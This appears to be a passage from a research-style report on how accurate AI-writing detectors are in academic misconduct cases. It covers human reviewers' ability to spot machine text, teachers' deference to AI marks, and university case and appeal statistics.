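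Error rates also vary with the kind of text. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false flags were on fiction. GPTZero missed 15% of the new abstracts that Gemini wrote from recent articles but under 1% of Epoch AI's plainly prompted passages. The abstracts averaged about 180 words against 500 for the passages, which probably accounts for part of the gap. A detector's good result on essays therefore gives an instructor little evidence of how it will perform on lab reports, short reflections or discussion posts.

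Changing the score cutoff had little effect in the newer tests. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of recent original abstracts that Pangram flagged from 15.8% to 14.9%, and the share of rewritten ones from 85.1% to 79.8%. Most scores must have been close to 0 or 1, so a moderate change in the cutoff affected few texts. In Isley and colleagues' data, the decision whether to count "mixed" as AI made a much larger difference. A university that wants fewer false accusations may therefore gain more from ignoring labels such as "mixed" than from raising the cutoff slightly.

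The largest differences in error rates depend on whether flagging permitted AI editing counts as an error. GPTZero's error rate is 0% on untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and 37.6% if Gemini's rewrites of the same abstracts count as honest work. The study can therefore be cited accurately as evidence that GPTZero almost never accuses innocent writers or that it often does. A university can settle the question for itself only by stating what AI help it allows and then testing the detector on examples of that help.

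### From the laboratory to a live case

Most of the texts in these tests were not coursework. Students write coursework for marks, often in a hurry, from lecture slides and an assignment sheet, and many essays in one class answer the same question. None of the five tests in the table used work written under those conditions. The admissions essays come closest, but they are personal statements of at most 500 words, and a detector may perform quite differently on a 3,000-word essay on contract law.

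A test's results also apply only to the detector version tested. Epoch AI notes that vendors can update their products without notice, so it recorded version numbers. A panel that cites a published error rate would need to know whether its own score came from the same version and used the same labels. If the instructor used a free website with no version number, the panel cannot find out.

A university can't easily measure a detector's error rate from its own misconduct cases. Researchers can count false positives in a controlled test because they know who wrote each text, but in a misconduct case authorship is in dispute. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, call detectors' estimates unverifiable. Case outcomes don't reliably show whether a flag was correct, since a panel may clear a student only because the evidence was too weak, or find against her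 because it relied on the flag.

A university could follow Garland's recommendation to test the detector on work known to be human-written, using its own archive of essays from before ChatGPT. It would need permission to process old student work this way, and the results would not cover students whose writing has changed since 2022. They would still be more useful to a panel than an average from a vendor's benchmark.

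The main limitation of these tests is that they measure detectors without human review, so they can't show how many false flags would lead to unjust findings. When a detector wrongly flags 90 honest essays, nine students face an unjust finding if reviewers recognise nine in ten of the essays as human-written, and 81 do if reviewers recognise only one in ten.

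## Experiments on how people judge flagged work

How many of those 90 honest students are cleared depends on how well reviewers can recognise machine-written text without help, and how well they can correct a machine's mistake after seeing its result. Researchers have mostly tested these two skills separately.

### Teachers and markers in the first tests

In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues showed 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers a mix of ChatGPT essays and essays by students learning English. Neither group could reliably pick out the ChatGPT essays, and both were too confident in their judgments. Reviewing earlier research in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) add that the experienced teachers did slightly better on good essays but failed on weak ones, apparently because they did not realise that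 a chatbot can write badly on request.

Teachers did better when they saw two essays side by side. In 2023, Cox, Heyman and colleagues gave 69 high school teachers pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT, and asked which was which. The teachers were right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither their confidence nor their experience with ChatGPT predicted their accuracy. They were more likely to mistake a student's essay for ChatGPT's when it was well written.

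For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) used fake student accounts to submit 63 unedited GPT-4 answers to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading in summer 2023. The markers did not know about the experiment, and the exam software had no AI detector. Markers raised a concern of any kind about four of the 63 answers and mentioned AI in two of those cases. They flagged none of the 17 full-length essays. On average, the GPT-4 answers earned marks about half a degree class higher than those of real students.

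Markers did not report 94% of the AI submissions, but nobody had asked them to look for AI. They might have recognised more if asked, and some may have had suspicions they didn't think they could prove. The study also can't show how often markers suspect honest work, because nobody knows which of the 1,134 real submissions were honest.

### Admissions officers

Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to look for AI writing in application essays for the master's program where they worked. The researchers chose 100 essays on one topic from 2023 and 2024, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI, and matched the two halves on the applicants' backgrounds. The officers rated each essay from 1 ("very likely human") to 6 ("very likely AI"). Four of them rated all 100 and one rated 60.

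The officers' ratings had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.70, so if an AI essay and a human essay were picked at random, an officer's ratings would put them in the right order about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Cox and colleagues' teachers reached the same level on pairs. *DEDICAITE*, a study of university teachers, also cites a figure of about 70% from earlier tests of medical and humanities scholars.

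The officers' result measures agreement with GPTZero, since nobody knows for certain who wrote the essays. GPTZero rarely flagged this program's essays from before ChatGPT, so most of the 50 "AI" essays were probably machine-written. The "human" half is less certain because GPTZero may have missed some AI essays. Spotting one of those would have lowered an officer's score, so the officers may be somewhat better than 0.70 suggests.

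Even so, the officers would make poor detectors on their own. GPTZero had labelled the essay AI in 67.8% of their ratings on the AI side of the scale, and human in 70.4% of their ratings on the human side. These figures imply that the officers suspected about 71% of the AI essays and 33% of the human ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 essays were machine-written, readers with those rates would suspect about 700 students correctly and 3,000 wrongly.

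The officers also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. One gave nearly every essay a 2, whatever its origin. An officer who reviewed flagged work this way would clear almost every student, guilty or honest.

### Readers who write with language models

Some people are far better than others at recognizing AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles from American newspapers and magazines, mixed with articles that a language model had written from the same headlines. In a first batch of 60 articles, four readers who did not use language models for writing suspected 56.7% of the AI articles and 51.7% of the human ones. This was close to chance, yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. Five others, who often used language models to write or edit, caught 92.7% of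 the AI articles and wrongly suspected 4% of the human ones.

The five experienced readers went on to judge 300 articles in all, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or humanized to make them harder to recognise. Their majority vote was wrong on one article, and only Pangram's detector did about as well. Nobody had trained the readers or told them which of their answers were correct.

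Five people are a small basis for a general claim, and the researchers recruited four of them because the first had done well. Reassuringly, those four also did well, but individual readers still made serious mistakes. One caught only five of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro model and none of the 30 humanized ones. Another wrongly suspected nine of the 30 human articles in one batch. The other four could outvote a reader who made such mistakes, but an instructor deciding alone has no such check.

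The human articles also came from professional journalists, most of whom presumably had editors. None came from students or from people identified as second-language writers, so the false positive rate for student work could be much higher. The majority vote made no errors on the 150 human articles, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 2%, even for journalism.

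The inexperienced readers treated "fancy" words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and they wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines. The experienced readers knew which words the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. Universities teach students to write in a neutral tone with a technical vocabulary, so an inexperienced reviewer may suspect students who write as they were taught.

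### Why the results differ

Milička and colleagues point out that these studies differ in almost everything, including the readers, the texts, the models and how the researchers presented the task. For example, experience made no difference in Cox and colleagues' test and a very large difference in Russell and colleagues'. But in 2023, experience with ChatGPT could mean a few months of trying it out, whereas Russell and colleagues' best readers regularly worked with machine-written prose.

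How hard it is to spot AI writing also depends on the task. The teachers in Cox and colleagues' study knew that exactly one essay in each pair came from ChatGPT, which makes the choice easier. The markers in Scarfe and colleagues' study had no reason to expect any AI-written work. A reviewer with a flagged essay knows to look for AI but has only one text to judge, and usually doesn't know what share of flagged students are honest.

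Milička and colleagues' experiment suggests that practice helps only if people learn whether they were right. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. A person had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4o had written the other in the same style. Half the participants learned the answer after each pair. They became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy more closely. The other half made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

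Instructors who handle misconduct cases rarely find out whether they judged an essay correctly, because the outcome of a case often doesn't show who wrote it. They could therefore review flagged essays for years and become more confident without getting any better at recognising AI-written text.

### Suspicion can cost marks without an accusation

A reader who suspects AI use can penalise the student without reporting it. The admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' experiment also rated the quality of each essay on a six-point scale. They rated an essay about 0.11 points lower for every step towards "very likely AI", after adjustment for an automated measure of quality, the applicant's background and GPTZero's label. The label itself made no detectable difference, so an honest applicant whose essay seemed machine-written probably lost about as much as one who had used AI.

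Suspicion may not have caused the lower ratings. An essay might be bland in a way the automated measure missed, and that blandness could make an officer both dislike it and suspect AI.

A similar penalty appeared in the program's real decisions for 2023 and 2024. The program banned generative AI but did not run essays through a detector. Isley and colleagues later ran them through GPTZero and found that, among applicants with similar records, each essay labelled as AI was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission. The gap grew to 2.6 points when they also compared essays of similar quality. Applicants who used AI had an average of 2.3 such essays, so their total disadvantage was between about 3.5 and 6 points. Unmeasured differences between applicants could account for part of it.

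If GPTZero was right, these applicants had broken a rule, but nobody told them they were suspected, so they had no chance to respond. The same can happen with coursework. If Lena's instructor thought her essay sounded like ChatGPT, the instructor could take marks off for "voice" or "originality" without referring the case. Lena would then have no allegation to contest, and the university's statistics would not include her.

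### Do teachers correct a machine's harsh mark?

The most direct experiment on whether educators correct a machine's errors concerns grades. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece and showed each of them one piece of student work in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist beside the work showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The suggested mark was always wrong, either too harsh for work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, or too lenient for work with only one, which deserved 2. The researchers also randomly assigned teachers to be told that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system.

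Each teacher then gave a mark. Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the deserved one.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Deserved mark | Average error, colleague's label | Average error, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggestion was harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger if teachers thought the suggestion came from AI. The 22% is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38, where the adjustment accounts for the teachers' subject, county, age, education and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%, so the label lowered the student's mark by two or three tenths of a point out of ten.

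The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient suggestions. But the confidence interval includes effects as large as the one for harsh marks, in either direction, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect. In a combined analysis, the researchers did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

A larger problem is that considerable error remained under either label. When the suggestion came from a colleague, the average error was still 1.38 points, even though the checklist showed why the harsh suggestion was three points too low. The experiment had no group that marked the work without a suggestion, so it is unclear how much of that error the suggestion caused. The result is still a reason to worry about the later stages of a misconduct case, where an officer receives a colleague's referral as well as a score.

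The teachers deferred to AI even though, on average, they viewed it somewhat unfavourably. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.3 for its ethical acceptability. They also rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". A university therefore can't assume that sceptical staff will catch a detector's mistakes.

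The article attributes most of the effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI as competent. This explanation is less convincing than the result. It is hard to reconcile with the finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both the harsh and the lenient case. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may be justifications of that choice. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

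Goulas and colleagues tested grading, not judgments about authorship. Their 22% cannot be converted into a share of false flags that reviewers would uphold, although reviewers might defer to a false flag in a similar way because it is also an error against the student. The teachers had a checklist with the right answer, but no such checklist exists for who wrote an essay. They also completed the survey in about seven minutes, with no real student at risk. An instructor may take more care over a real accusation, or less if it concerns the last of 150 essays. A registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, gives some teachers an AI assistant designed to be harsh, but it also concerns marking.

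### Judging whether a detector is right

In *ExaGPT*, Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) came closer to the misconduct reviewer's task by showing people a detector's verdict along with its evidence. They compared four research detectors, including one that highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict and their own system, ExaGPT, which matched each phrase with similar phrases from known human and machine texts. Four people with a background in language technology judged 96 verdicts per detector. The researchers had arranged for half of the verdicts to be wrong.

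The participants correctly judged whether the verdict was right in 61.5% of cases with ExaGPT and in 47.9% to 57.3% with the others. Accepting every verdict would have scored 50%. With 96 cases, chance alone could easily shift a result by ten percentage points, so only ExaGPT's score is distinguishable from blind acceptance, and barely so. Although these participants knew more about detectors than most instructors do, the highlighted words helped them very little.

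The test had no condition in which people judged the texts without a verdict, so it doesn't show whether the verdicts swayed them. Research on other tasks suggests that they might. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports that in earlier experiments, people who saw a wrong AI prediction did worse than they would have done alone. Explanations tended to make people accept predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. This is a concern for detectors such as the one in *Show, Don't TELL* (2026), which explains its verdict so that users can judge for themselves. A clear reason for a false flag might persuade a reviewer more than a percentage alone.

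A better test would give instructors real student essays of known authorship and show a commercial detector's score to some of them, chosen at random. It would measure how many more honest students instructors suspect when they see the score. Without such an experiment, researchers can only calculate how well reviewers of a given ability would do.

### What a reviewer adds to 890 flags

In the earlier example, a course bans all machine-written text and the software flags 890 essays, of which 800 are machine-written and 90 are honest. A reviewer who confirms every flag makes 800 correct findings and 90 false ones, the same as the software alone.

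Suppose a reviewer reads each essay and confirms 65% of the guilty cases and 35% of the honest ones. An AUC of 0.70 gives roughly these rates if her ratings follow the usual bell curves and she makes both kinds of mistake equally often. If her mistakes are also independent of the detector's, she confirms 520 guilty cases and about 32 honest ones. Her review removes about 58 false findings but also dismisses 280 true ones, almost five for each honest student she clears.

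The table compares her with other reviewers. The two rows based on Russell and colleagues' readers depend on the assumption that those readers would judge flagged student essays as accurately as they judged articles, which is optimistic for the experienced group. The rates in these rows are the five readers' averages over all 300 articles.

| Reviewer | Guilty cases confirmed | Honest cases confirmed | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are true |
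|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms every flag | 100% | 100% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers | 57% | 52% | 454 | 47 | 91% |
| Independent reviewer | 65% | 35% | 520 | 32 | 94% |
| Russell and colleagues' experienced readers | 87% | 6% | 695 | 5 | 99% |

The inexperienced readers would halve the number of false findings, but only because they would dismiss nearly half of all cases. Dismissing the same number of cases at random would prevent almost as many false findings. The number of honest students a reviewer clears is therefore misleading without the number of guilty students she clears.

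The independent reviewer does better than a lottery, but her judgment is weak evidence compared with the flag. Of the 338 students she clears, 280 are guilty, so a flag that she doubts is still right 83% of the time. If the standard of proof is "more likely than not" and the panel trusts these figures, her doubt alone does not justify clearing anyone. To bring the chance of guilt below 50%, the panel would need evidence about nine times as likely to come from an honest student as from a guilty one. An honest student is less than twice as likely as a guilty one to make a favourable impression on her. A detailed version history might be strong enough evidence, if it is hard to fake.

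Her reading matters more when the detector is worse. In the earlier example with 400 correct and 380 false flags, she would confirm the flags on 260 guilty students and 133 honest ones. A flag she confirmed would be right 66% of the time, and one she doubted only 36% of the time, so her opinion could decide a case under the "more likely than not" standard, although about a third of the students she found guilty would be honest.

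If a second reviewer of the same ability checked only the cases the first had confirmed, and judged them independently, about 338 true findings and 11 false ones would remain. The two reviewers are unlikely to judge independently if both read the same essay and the second also reads the first one's letter.

### When the reviewer and the detector share a weakness

If the reviewer and the software react to the same features of style, the calculation underestimates her errors. Her 35% error rate applies to honest essays in general, but the detector flagged the 90 honest essays in her pile because something about them resembled machine writing. If it was their formal vocabulary or regular sentences, she may find them suspicious for the same reason.

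Suppose she confirms 70% of the flagged honest essays. She may also confirm 70% of the flagged machine-written ones, because the detector selects the essays that look most like AI. That gives 560 true findings and 63 false ones, so 90% of her findings are correct, the same as with the flags alone. Her 267 overturned flags would look to an outsider like careful and independent review, but honest students were no more likely than guilty ones to have their flags overturned.

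There is some evidence that detectors and human readers respond to the same cues. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, research abstracts with longer words and more academic vocabulary tended to get higher detector scores. Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers were also suspicious of unusual words. This doesn't prove that detectors and readers make the same mistakes, because some of the long words may have come from AI. To find out, researchers would have to show readers a mix of human-written essays, including some that a detector had wrongly flagged and some that it had not flagged.

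People easily miss this kind of overlap. *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026), a study of online forum posts, quotes an instructor who says two detectors identified a text as AI and adds that "the cheating jumps off the page even without the detector". The instructor may be right about the student, but an impression formed after seeing two scores would not be independent of them.

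In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists make a similar mistake, treating their own information and an AI's prediction as statistically independent. The radiologists also gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias, so one can't assume that every expert defers to a machine. On average, seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their performance.

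Contextual information that the AI lacked did improve it. For a misconduct reviewer, the equivalent would be process evidence or a viva. Rereading the essay cannot provide this information, and Garland's limits on detectors given only one text apply equally to a person who reads only that text.

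## Surveys and case counts from universities and schools

A reviewer who wants evidence beyond the essay's text has to look for it, for example by checking the version history or talking to the student. Surveys and interviews give some idea of how teachers do this, and universities' records show the outcomes of cases. Neither source establishes who wrote the work, so they don't directly show how many findings were wrong.

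### What teachers do with a flag

Detectors are common in American schools. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, surveyed 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit. According to The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* (2026), 43% of them used AI detectors in the 2024–25 school year. Education Week (2024) reported that 68% of the 460 teachers in an earlier CDT survey used detectors regularly. Use may not have fallen, since Laird and colleagues write that detectors play a growing role, and the two surveys may have worded the question differently.

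K-12 Dive reported that, in CDT's data for 2023–24, only about a third of teachers had received guidance on how to respond to suspected violations of their school's AI rules, and 37% had training in spotting AI use. In the 2025 survey, 71% agreed that student AI use had given teachers the extra burden of working out whether work was a student's own.

Teachers who use a detector don't necessarily trust it. Chowdhury and Khan (2026), in *Evaluation in the Age of AI*, asked 20 people in higher education in North America and Bangladesh about detection software. Fifteen said their institution relied on it heavily, but only four had high confidence in its accuracy and fairness. The sample was small and included some students, so it illustrates this attitude but can't establish how common it is among teachers. Goulas and colleagues' experiment with Greek teachers showed that distrust doesn't guarantee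 a careful check.

A careful check can be fairly simple. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes how John Grady, who teaches at a high school near Cleveland, checks essays. He runs every essay through GPTZero and looks further if the result is above 50%. Before accusing anyone, he opens the revision history, which the detector didn't have, to see how long the student spent writing and how many edits they made. If there was little of either, he asks the student to explain the flag. By his estimate, about three-quarters of those who used AI admit it, and they rewrite the essay for less credit. He can't know how many of the students who deny it are honest.

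University staff may have too little time to investigate suspected AI use. In *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the student union magazine *Farrago*, a University of Melbourne tutor said that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a proper investigation of whether AI wrote one takes about two hours. The tutor also described backlogs of several months and pressure to refer fewer cases.

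A student in the same article waited four months for an allegation based on inconsistent referencing and a Turnitin score above 50%. At the hearing, which lasted about five minutes, the panel asked only whether the student could think of a reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated. Staff dropped the case a week later. The question was a poor test of authorship, because an honest student has no special knowledge of why a detector made a mistake. The panel would have learned more from two or three questions about the essay's argument.

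The University of Melbourne says a Turnitin report is not enough for an allegation and that staff must consider other evidence. Its student union's advocacy service told Farrago that many allegations in 2023 were based on the score alone. The service said that training and policy changes in 2025 had improved matters, and that officers now often ask for drafts, editing histories and a verbal explanation.

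Integrity officers at the University of South Australia (UniSA) worked without a detector. According to UniSA slides from about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, they questioned students, checked for invented references, examined writing style and held structured interviews. The slides list a "lack of solid evidence" among the difficulties. Officers can easily verify that a reference is invented, but a change in style leaves them about as uncertain as a detector score would.

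### Marks lost without a formal case

Some teachers penalise suspected AI use themselves. Jiahui Luo and Phillip Dawson interviewed 33 academics in and around Hong Kong for a study described in Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* (2025). Some lowered marks even where the assignment allowed AI. One argued that if two essays were equally good, the student who had not used AI was more capable and deserved the higher grade. Academics changed their minds when the interviewers pointed out that the rules permitted declared use, which suggests that some had never compared their own standard with the written rules. Lecturers in the humanities were more likely to deduct marks.

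Luo and Dawson would still allow a deduction if AI kept the student from demonstrating what the assignment was meant to test, such as writing skill in a language course. Their interviews show that some academics impose informal penalties and how they justify them, but 33 people are too few to show how common the penalties are.

NPR reports a case in which a teacher seems to have lowered a student's grade without discussing the accusation with her. Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, received a message with a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment about music. She denied it and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher didn't reply and lowered her grade. Her mother met the teacher in mid-November, about two months after the accusation, and says the teacher had not seen Ostovitz's message and no longer believed she had used AI. The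 school district had not bought the detector and advised its teachers not to rely on such tools. Ostovitz now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

In other cases, the student agrees to the penalty. Beth, a former University of Melbourne student, told Australia's ABC that the university had twice accused her of using AI and offered what she called "an effective plea bargain". Bergin (2025), in *Over a dozen unis are using AI to catch AI*, reports that Beth was 19 the first time and accepted a loss of four marks to avoid a formal finding because she was too frightened to keep arguing. The second time, during her honours year, she was faced with rewriting an entire essay, and she left the degree. The university would not comment on the claim that it encouraged students to admit wrongdoing.

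An informal settlement can be easier on a student than a hearing, particularly a guilty student who gets a second chance. But it also gives an innocent student a reason to accept a small, certain penalty rather than go through a long dispute with an uncertain outcome.

### Australian Catholic University

The most detailed public account of one university's caseload is Bergin's (2025) ABC report on Australian Catholic University, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*. It cites internal documents that recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated" but would not say how many students the university had wrongly accused. She said that investigators had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of the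 confirmed breaches involved AI.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If 5,400 of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, 600 concerned something else. AI accounted for only half of the confirmed breaches, so if cases kept the same label throughout, at most about 600 AI breaches were confirmed, or one for every nine AI referrals. Subtracting those 1,200 breaches and the 1,500 dismissals leaves about 3,300 referrals with some other outcome. Some may have ended as "poor academic practice", ACU's category for minor offences. Others may have been unresolved, or have begun as suspected AI use and ended in a finding of ordinary plagiarism. Or the ABC's figures may be too high, as Broadley said. Without a breakdown, nobody outside the university can tell what share of its AI allegations failed.

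Students told Bergin that they heard of the accusation at the end of the semester, had little time to respond and then waited months. Madeleine, a nursing student on her final placement, waited six months before ACU cleared her. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, and she believes this is partly why she didn't get a graduate job. ACU's complaints team told another student that ten weeks was within the time allowed for issuing an allegation, and cited the number of referrals and a staff shortage. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had not always been timely, said the university regretted the effect on some students, and reported significant improvements since.

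ACU's integrity officers asked students for handwritten and typed notes and their internet search histories. Notes can be good evidence of how someone wrote an essay, but a search history is much less useful to an honest student. It could show a visit to ChatGPT but could not rule out its use on another device. Broadley said the university no longer asked for this material.

One paramedic student at ACU supplied dozens of pages after Turnitin flagged 84% of his essay as AI-generated. When he asked for the university's additional evidence, he received a copy of the essay without the highlighting. The university later cleared him.

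Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, a guide for staff, told them not to refer a student on a Turnitin flag alone. The other signs it lists range from fabricated references, which an officer can check, to an "absence of typographical errors", which an honest student can achieve with a spelling checker. Broadley said the university immediately dismissed any case that rested only on the detector, but the ABC's documents indicated that it regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. Both accounts could be partly right if staff added a weak sign from the list to the Turnitin flag and counted the two as separate evidence.

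On 12 March 2025, Australian Catholic University (2025) told staff that it would switch off its AI detector on 17 March as a pilot but keep the similarity reports. Bergin writes that the university had found the tool ineffective and had known of problems with it for more than a year. *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, an article by the consultancy CAQA, mentions concerns that the tool was unreliable, missed AI text and let students see little of how it worked. Lecturers could still refer suspected AI use with other evidence. Students were still complaining online about accusations in September 2025.

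### Case counts in Britain and Ireland

Freedom-of-information requests have produced figures from many other universities. The table gives the figures that cover both suspected cases and outcomes. The first three rows come from Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024), the fourth from Scottish Legal News' *AI cheating cases on the rise among Scots law students* and the last from Irish Examiner's *416 cases of students suspected of using AI to cheat*.

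| University | Period | Suspected AI cases | Penalised, upheld or confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | 2023–24 | 92 | 79 | 86% |
| Queen Mary, London | 2023–24 | 89 | 89 | 100% |
| Glasgow | 2023–24 | 130 | 78, with others pending | At least 60% |
| Glasgow Caledonian, law students | 2024–25 | 29 | 17 | 59% |
| Galway | Not stated | 298 | 285 | 96% |

The Times found similar results in an earlier count. At the Russell Group universities that kept figures, an average of 74 students faced an investigation and 51 (69%) received a punishment, according to The Boar's *Universities struggle to detect flagrant AI usage amongst students, leaving few punished* (2025).

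Much of the variation may come from how each university defines a suspected case. One may count every email from a worried lecturer, and another only the cases that an integrity officer has accepted. Some cases also end in a finding between guilt and innocence. Of the 12 Glasgow Caledonian cases that did not end in a finding of misconduct, six were judged "poor academic practice" and six were not upheld. The university upheld all eight of its cases the year before and all 15 in the part of the following year for which it had figures, so one year's percentage is a poor guide to the next year's.

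The number of cases depends heavily on local practice. Stirling recorded 43 cases of inappropriate AI use by law students in 2024–25, while Strathclyde had investigated one law student for cheating of any kind in five years. Queen's University Belfast reported no suspected AI cases for 2022–23 and 2023–24. These gaps probably reflect differences in what staff notice, think they can prove and settle informally more than differences in students' honesty. At Technological University of the Shannon, for instance, a lecturer who suspects AI use speaks to the student and asks for a new version.

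Changes in case counts over time are just as hard to interpret. Northumbria's AI cases rose from 101 in 2022–23 to 293 a year later and then fell to 171, according to Spark Sunderland. Students may have used AI less or hidden it better, or lecturers may have changed their assignments or stopped referring cases they expected to lose.

None of these counts separates cases that began with software from those that began with a person's suspicion. Thomas Lancaster, an academic integrity researcher at Imperial College London, told Scottish Legal News that citing law from the wrong country is one of the main ways AI misuse comes to light, and a lecturer can notice that without a detector. The high rates in the table therefore don't show that panels uphold most detector flags. The counts also exclude flags that instructors looked at and dropped, so the share of flags that reach a hearing is unknown.

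That share is probably small. Roberts reports in *Catch them or trust them?* that, according to Turnitin, 10% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 contained more than 80% AI-written text. At that rate, a university with 100,000 submissions a year would have 10,000 such essays. Reviewing them at the two hours each that the Melbourne tutor suggested would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for 12 people. Some of the essays would come from courses that allow AI, and Turnitin's figure depends on its own detector. Still, no university could review every high score thoroughly without many more staff, so someone has to choose which students to pursue.

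### The flags that nobody opened

Remote exam proctoring provides some evidence on whether anyone looked at a flag, which these counts leave out. Proctoring software records a student taking a test at home and marks behaviour that might be cheating. It was meant to save instructors time by letting them go straight to the suspicious moments in the video (eCampus News, 2021). In May 2021 ProctorU, an American proctoring company, announced that it would stop selling monitoring that relied on AI alone.

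Meazure Learning decided to stop offering AI-only proctoring mainly because schools and universities were hardly reviewing the flags. According to its announcement, *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI*, they had reviewed only about 11% of flagged sessions, and a separate audit at the University of Iowa found that faculty had reviewed 14%.

Inside Higher Ed gives almost the same numbers, but as shares of faculty members instead of sessions, and the two measures can differ widely. If nine instructors with ten flags each review none, and a tenth reviews all 110 of theirs, 10% of instructors have reviewed any flags, but 55% of flags have been reviewed. The intended figure for ProctorU's customers is probably 11% of sessions, because the announcement gives the company's own version. The Iowa figure is less certain because both accounts of it are second-hand.

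These flags should have been easier to review than an AI score, because an instructor could watch the recording and see that a student had spoken to her four-year-old or that the noise was a barking dog. Having that evidence was evidently not enough. Inside Higher Ed reported that instructors faced an "overload" of information, so lack of time seems to have been a large part of the problem.

The low review rate does not show how many students were harmed by it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, concluded that universities had punished students on unreviewed flags, perhaps most of the time. That is possible, but an instructor who never opens a flag may also take no action on it, so the student goes unpunished whether or not they cheated. Settling the question would require counting the penalties that followed unreviewed flags, which neither the ProctorU figure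 nor the Iowa figure does.

ProctorU also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sold monitoring by trained people. A ProctorU executive wrote in Times Higher Education's *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn’t work* that institutions either didn't do the checking or did it incorrectly. Higher Ed Dive reported that the company moved the first review to its own staff, who would watch the exam live or watch the recording afterwards.

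The 11% figure doesn't necessarily apply to essays. An instructor can forget about a proctoring flag because it is in a separate video, but Turnitin shows its AI score beside the essay she is marking. She is more likely to see the score and act on it, whether or not she checks it properly.

### Why a dismissal rate is not an error rate

A dismissal rate, or overturn rate, is a share of referred cases, which involve both honest and guilty students, not a share of all honest work. ACU's dismissal of a quarter of its referrals therefore doesn't mean that its detector was wrong a quarter of the time.

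In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, a detector correctly flags 800 and wrongly flags 90. If instructors refer all 890 students and the panel dismisses 222 cases, it may have cleared all 90 honest students, along with 132 guilty ones against whom the evidence was weak. Or it may have cleared only ten honest students and 212 guilty ones, leaving 80 honest students with a finding against them. The false positive rate is 1% and the dismissal rate is about 25% in both cases, so these rates alone don't determine how many honest students the review protects.

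Screening cases before they reach a panel also changes the dismissal rate. If instructors talked to students first and dropped 200 of those 222 cases, the panel would dismiss only 22 of the remaining 690, or 3%. All 89 cases at Queen Mary led to penalties, which could be because lecturers screened cases carefully, the panel was uncritical, or the university defined a suspected case narrowly.

### Errors that never reach an appeal

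Appeals reveal even fewer mistakes. If 20 of the 80 wrongly convicted students appeal and eight succeed, the university's records will show eight corrected errors, and the other 72 findings will look correct. Some of those students will have reasoned as Beth did. Others may have missed a deadline, or found that the rules did not let them reargue who wrote the essay. Only a small and unusual selection of the remaining cases reaches an ombudsman or a court.

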